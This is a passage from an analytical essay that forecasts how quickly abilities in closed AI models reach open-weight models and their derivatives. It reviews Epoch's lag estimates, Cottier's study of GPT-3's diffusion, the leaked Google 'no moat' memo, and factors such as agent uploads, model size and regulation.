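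Epoch also counts a statistical tie as catching up. It refits its index many times on resampled benchmark results, and the open model has to win in at least 5% of the refits. If Epoch required a strictly higher score, its average lag would rise from four months to six. It warns that even this may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed labs don't always release their best models.

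The lag also differs widely between skills, which a single figure doesn't show. In the November survey, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69% of the tasks on a software-engineering test, compared with 70% for Claude Fable 5, a closed model released in June. On a test of scientific work, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. A four-month lag may be too long for coding and is surely too short for science. AISI's estimate for hacking is in between, at four to seven months.

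Trends in the lag are harder to trust. Mozilla fitted METR's data on the length of tasks AI models can complete and found that open models lagged closed ones by about 4.4 months. Closed models doubled their task length every 5.5 months, so that lag means they could handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models could. Open models doubled theirs every 3.9 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but Mozilla also notes that the gap resets with every release cycle. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar cycle, in which a closed lab jumps ahead with a new method and others copy it. It found that in each new era, open models caught up with the first closed model in half the time they had taken in the era before, but it covers only three eras, so the trend is based on two comparisons.

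For the second term, a quantized copy takes about a day, a safety-stripped version about a week and a good fine-tune about a month.

The third term may now be short. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, noted that Qwen3.8-27B was one point behind the 753-billion-weight GLM-5.2. Epoch dates GLM-5.1 to 7 April 2026, so GLM-5.2 was at most about four months old when Qwen3.8-27B came out in August. Qwen3.8-27B was also one point behind a 1.7-trillion-weight version of DeepSeek V4 Pro from the same week. But models with equal index scores can differ in skill at a particular task, and small models usually store fewer facts. A delay of three months, give or take three, is a cautious allowance.

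The forecast adds three delays: four months (give or take two) for the lag, one month (give or take three weeks) for a good fine-tune, and three months (give or take three) for cheap hardware. The total is eight months. Because independent delays rarely all run long at once, their margins combine as √(2² + 0.75² + 3²), or about 3.7 months, and adding the worst cases would exaggerate the uncertainty. The 80% range is therefore roughly 4 to 12 months. An ability that first appears in a closed model in January 2027 would be widely modifiable around September.

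### Cottier's study of GPT-3's successors

For Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), Ben Cottier spent about 500 hours studying how models like OpenAI's GPT-3 spread to other developers. Cottier compared nine models and consulted about 30 experts. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. Within seven months DeepMind had a better model, but kept it private. It took 23 months for a model with available weights, Meta's OPT-175B, to match GPT-3.

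Even that figure depends on how good and how available a model must be to count. OPT-175B was about 2% less accurate than GPT-3 on average, right at Cottier's limit for "equally good", and researchers had to apply for the weights. Cottier was 90% confident that in mid-November 2022, nearly 30 months after GPT-3, there was still no clearly better model that anyone could download immediately.

Several of Cottier's percentages, like that one, describe the present, but two are forecasts that can be scored. Cottier gave a 70% chance that the three leading developers (Google, DeepMind and OpenAI) would become more closed about their language models, and a 65% chance that Google would open-source fewer of its best ones. Both came true. OpenAI withheld even GPT-4's size the following March, and Google's open Gemma models are much weaker than its closed Gemini models. The Brier scores of 0.09 and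 0.12 are good, but the two forecasts are so closely related that they amount to little more than one test.

Cottier's main explanation also still holds. The cost of computing power was the largest obstacle to building such a model, and running one was much cheaper than developing it. OPT-175B's final training run cost an estimated $1.7 million, compared with $12 million for GPT-3. Developers with large budgets still train nearly all the leading open models.

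Cottier left out leaks because they hadn't mattered until then, but LLaMA leaked about three months after the study's last edits. Anyone who took 23 months, the figure from a single case, as the base rate for the next closed model would also have forecast far too long a delay, since Epoch's average from January 2023 onwards was three months. Cottier didn't make that forecast and rated the study's predictions about future diffusion as low to medium confidence.

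### The "no moat" memo

The leaked Google memo contained a much bolder claim, that open-source developers were overtaking both Google and OpenAI because hobbyists could improve a small model within days for about $100. Fortune (2023) names its writer as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer, and says it circulated inside Google in early April 2023. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* and said they disagreed with it.

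Sernau was right about LoRA, which became the usual way to customise image models and a very common one for language models. Sernau also expected people who wanted an unrestricted language model to soon have plenty to choose from, as they already did with image models. The 10a Labs census found more than 12,000 unrestricted language models.

The forecast about quality was mostly wrong. Sernau described the best open models as "largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT", relying partly on tests in which people compared short chats. Open models have stayed within months of the leaders but have not passed them. Sernau also expected them to "eventually eclipse" OpenAI, but nobody can score that claim because it has no date. The failed DeepSeek-R1 download forecast was more useful in one respect, because it gave a number and a deadline that made it easy to see the forecast was wrong.

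Sernau also thought that cheap fine-tunes would accumulate until they beat models trained from scratch. Epoch's index allows a rough check. Llama 2's 70-billion-weight version scores 113, and Stability AI's fine-tune of it scores 116. Google's Gemma 2, released a year later with only 9 billion weights, scores 120. The margins of error overlap, but the fine-tune's three-point gain is consistent with the small gains that Kahana and colleagues found in the best fine-tunes. Small models did improve a great deal, as Sernau expected, but mainly because large companies kept training new ones.

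Sernau's business forecast was that people wouldn't pay for a restricted model when a free one was comparable. Mozilla reports that open models now account for about a third of AI use and 4% of revenue. Lower prices could explain the small revenue share. If open models cost a tenth as much, as Hugging Face found for some uses, a third of use would bring in about 5% of revenue. The two-thirds of use that still goes to closed models is stronger evidence against the forecast, but many of those customers may not consider the free models comparable, in which case the forecast doesn't apply to them.

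Sernau called Meta "the one clear winner", because outsiders were improving its model for nothing. That held until developers moved to Qwen.

### What could break the pattern

Automation is already changing the counts. The number of small applications that software agents created on Hugging Face each month rose from about 3,000 in April 2026 to 6,500 in September. An agent can make fifty quantizations that nobody wants, which would raise the 30-day count without any increase in use. Claude Code's share of agent traffic on the site also varied widely, from 67.8% in April to 6.4% in May and 44.4% in July, according to news.baeke.info. Requiring a minimum number of downloads would filter out some of these uploads, but agents may download files too.

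Larger models could have the opposite effect. In each of the first seven months of 2026, the largest Chinese open model had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion weights, according to 华尔街见闻. Models above 100 billion weights account for only 1% of downloads where the size is known. Several Chinese labs now concentrate on such models, and Hugging Face suggests that better quantization has removed the need to release small ones first. If labs stopped releasing small models, the record of hobbyists' work would be of little use in forecasting the next release. Alibaba, at least, has a good reason to keep releasing them, since Qwen3.8-27B received more than 13,000 likes in its first month.

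A decision not to publish a model's weights would matter more than a stricter licence. Licences can loosen, since Epoch lists Kimi K2 as restricted and Kimi K2.5 as unrestricted. Epoch lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through the company's servers. If the strongest Qwen models stay closed, derivatives will start from weaker parents, and the lag will grow even if each open release still gets as many derivatives as before.

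Regulation could suddenly disrupt the data on derivatives. According to Mozilla, the US government debated banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. An American ban would affect Hugging Face directly, but people could still share Chinese models on ModelScope. The count on Hugging Face might collapse even if the number of derivatives worldwide fell only slightly, so a question about worldwide spread shouldn't resolve on Hugging Face's count alone.

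Past cases can also help predict one part of an outcome but not another. The image record helped predict which video model people would misuse, but not who the victims would be. A forecaster can account for a possible break from past patterns by assigning it a probability. The range of 4 to 12 months implies a 90% chance that an ability becomes widely modifiable within a year if no major break occurs. If there is a 10% chance of a major break, and a 30% chance of meeting the deadline after one, the overall probability is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 84%. The one-day quantization question needs almost no such adjustment, because a law or a change of ownership is unlikely to take effect on that day.
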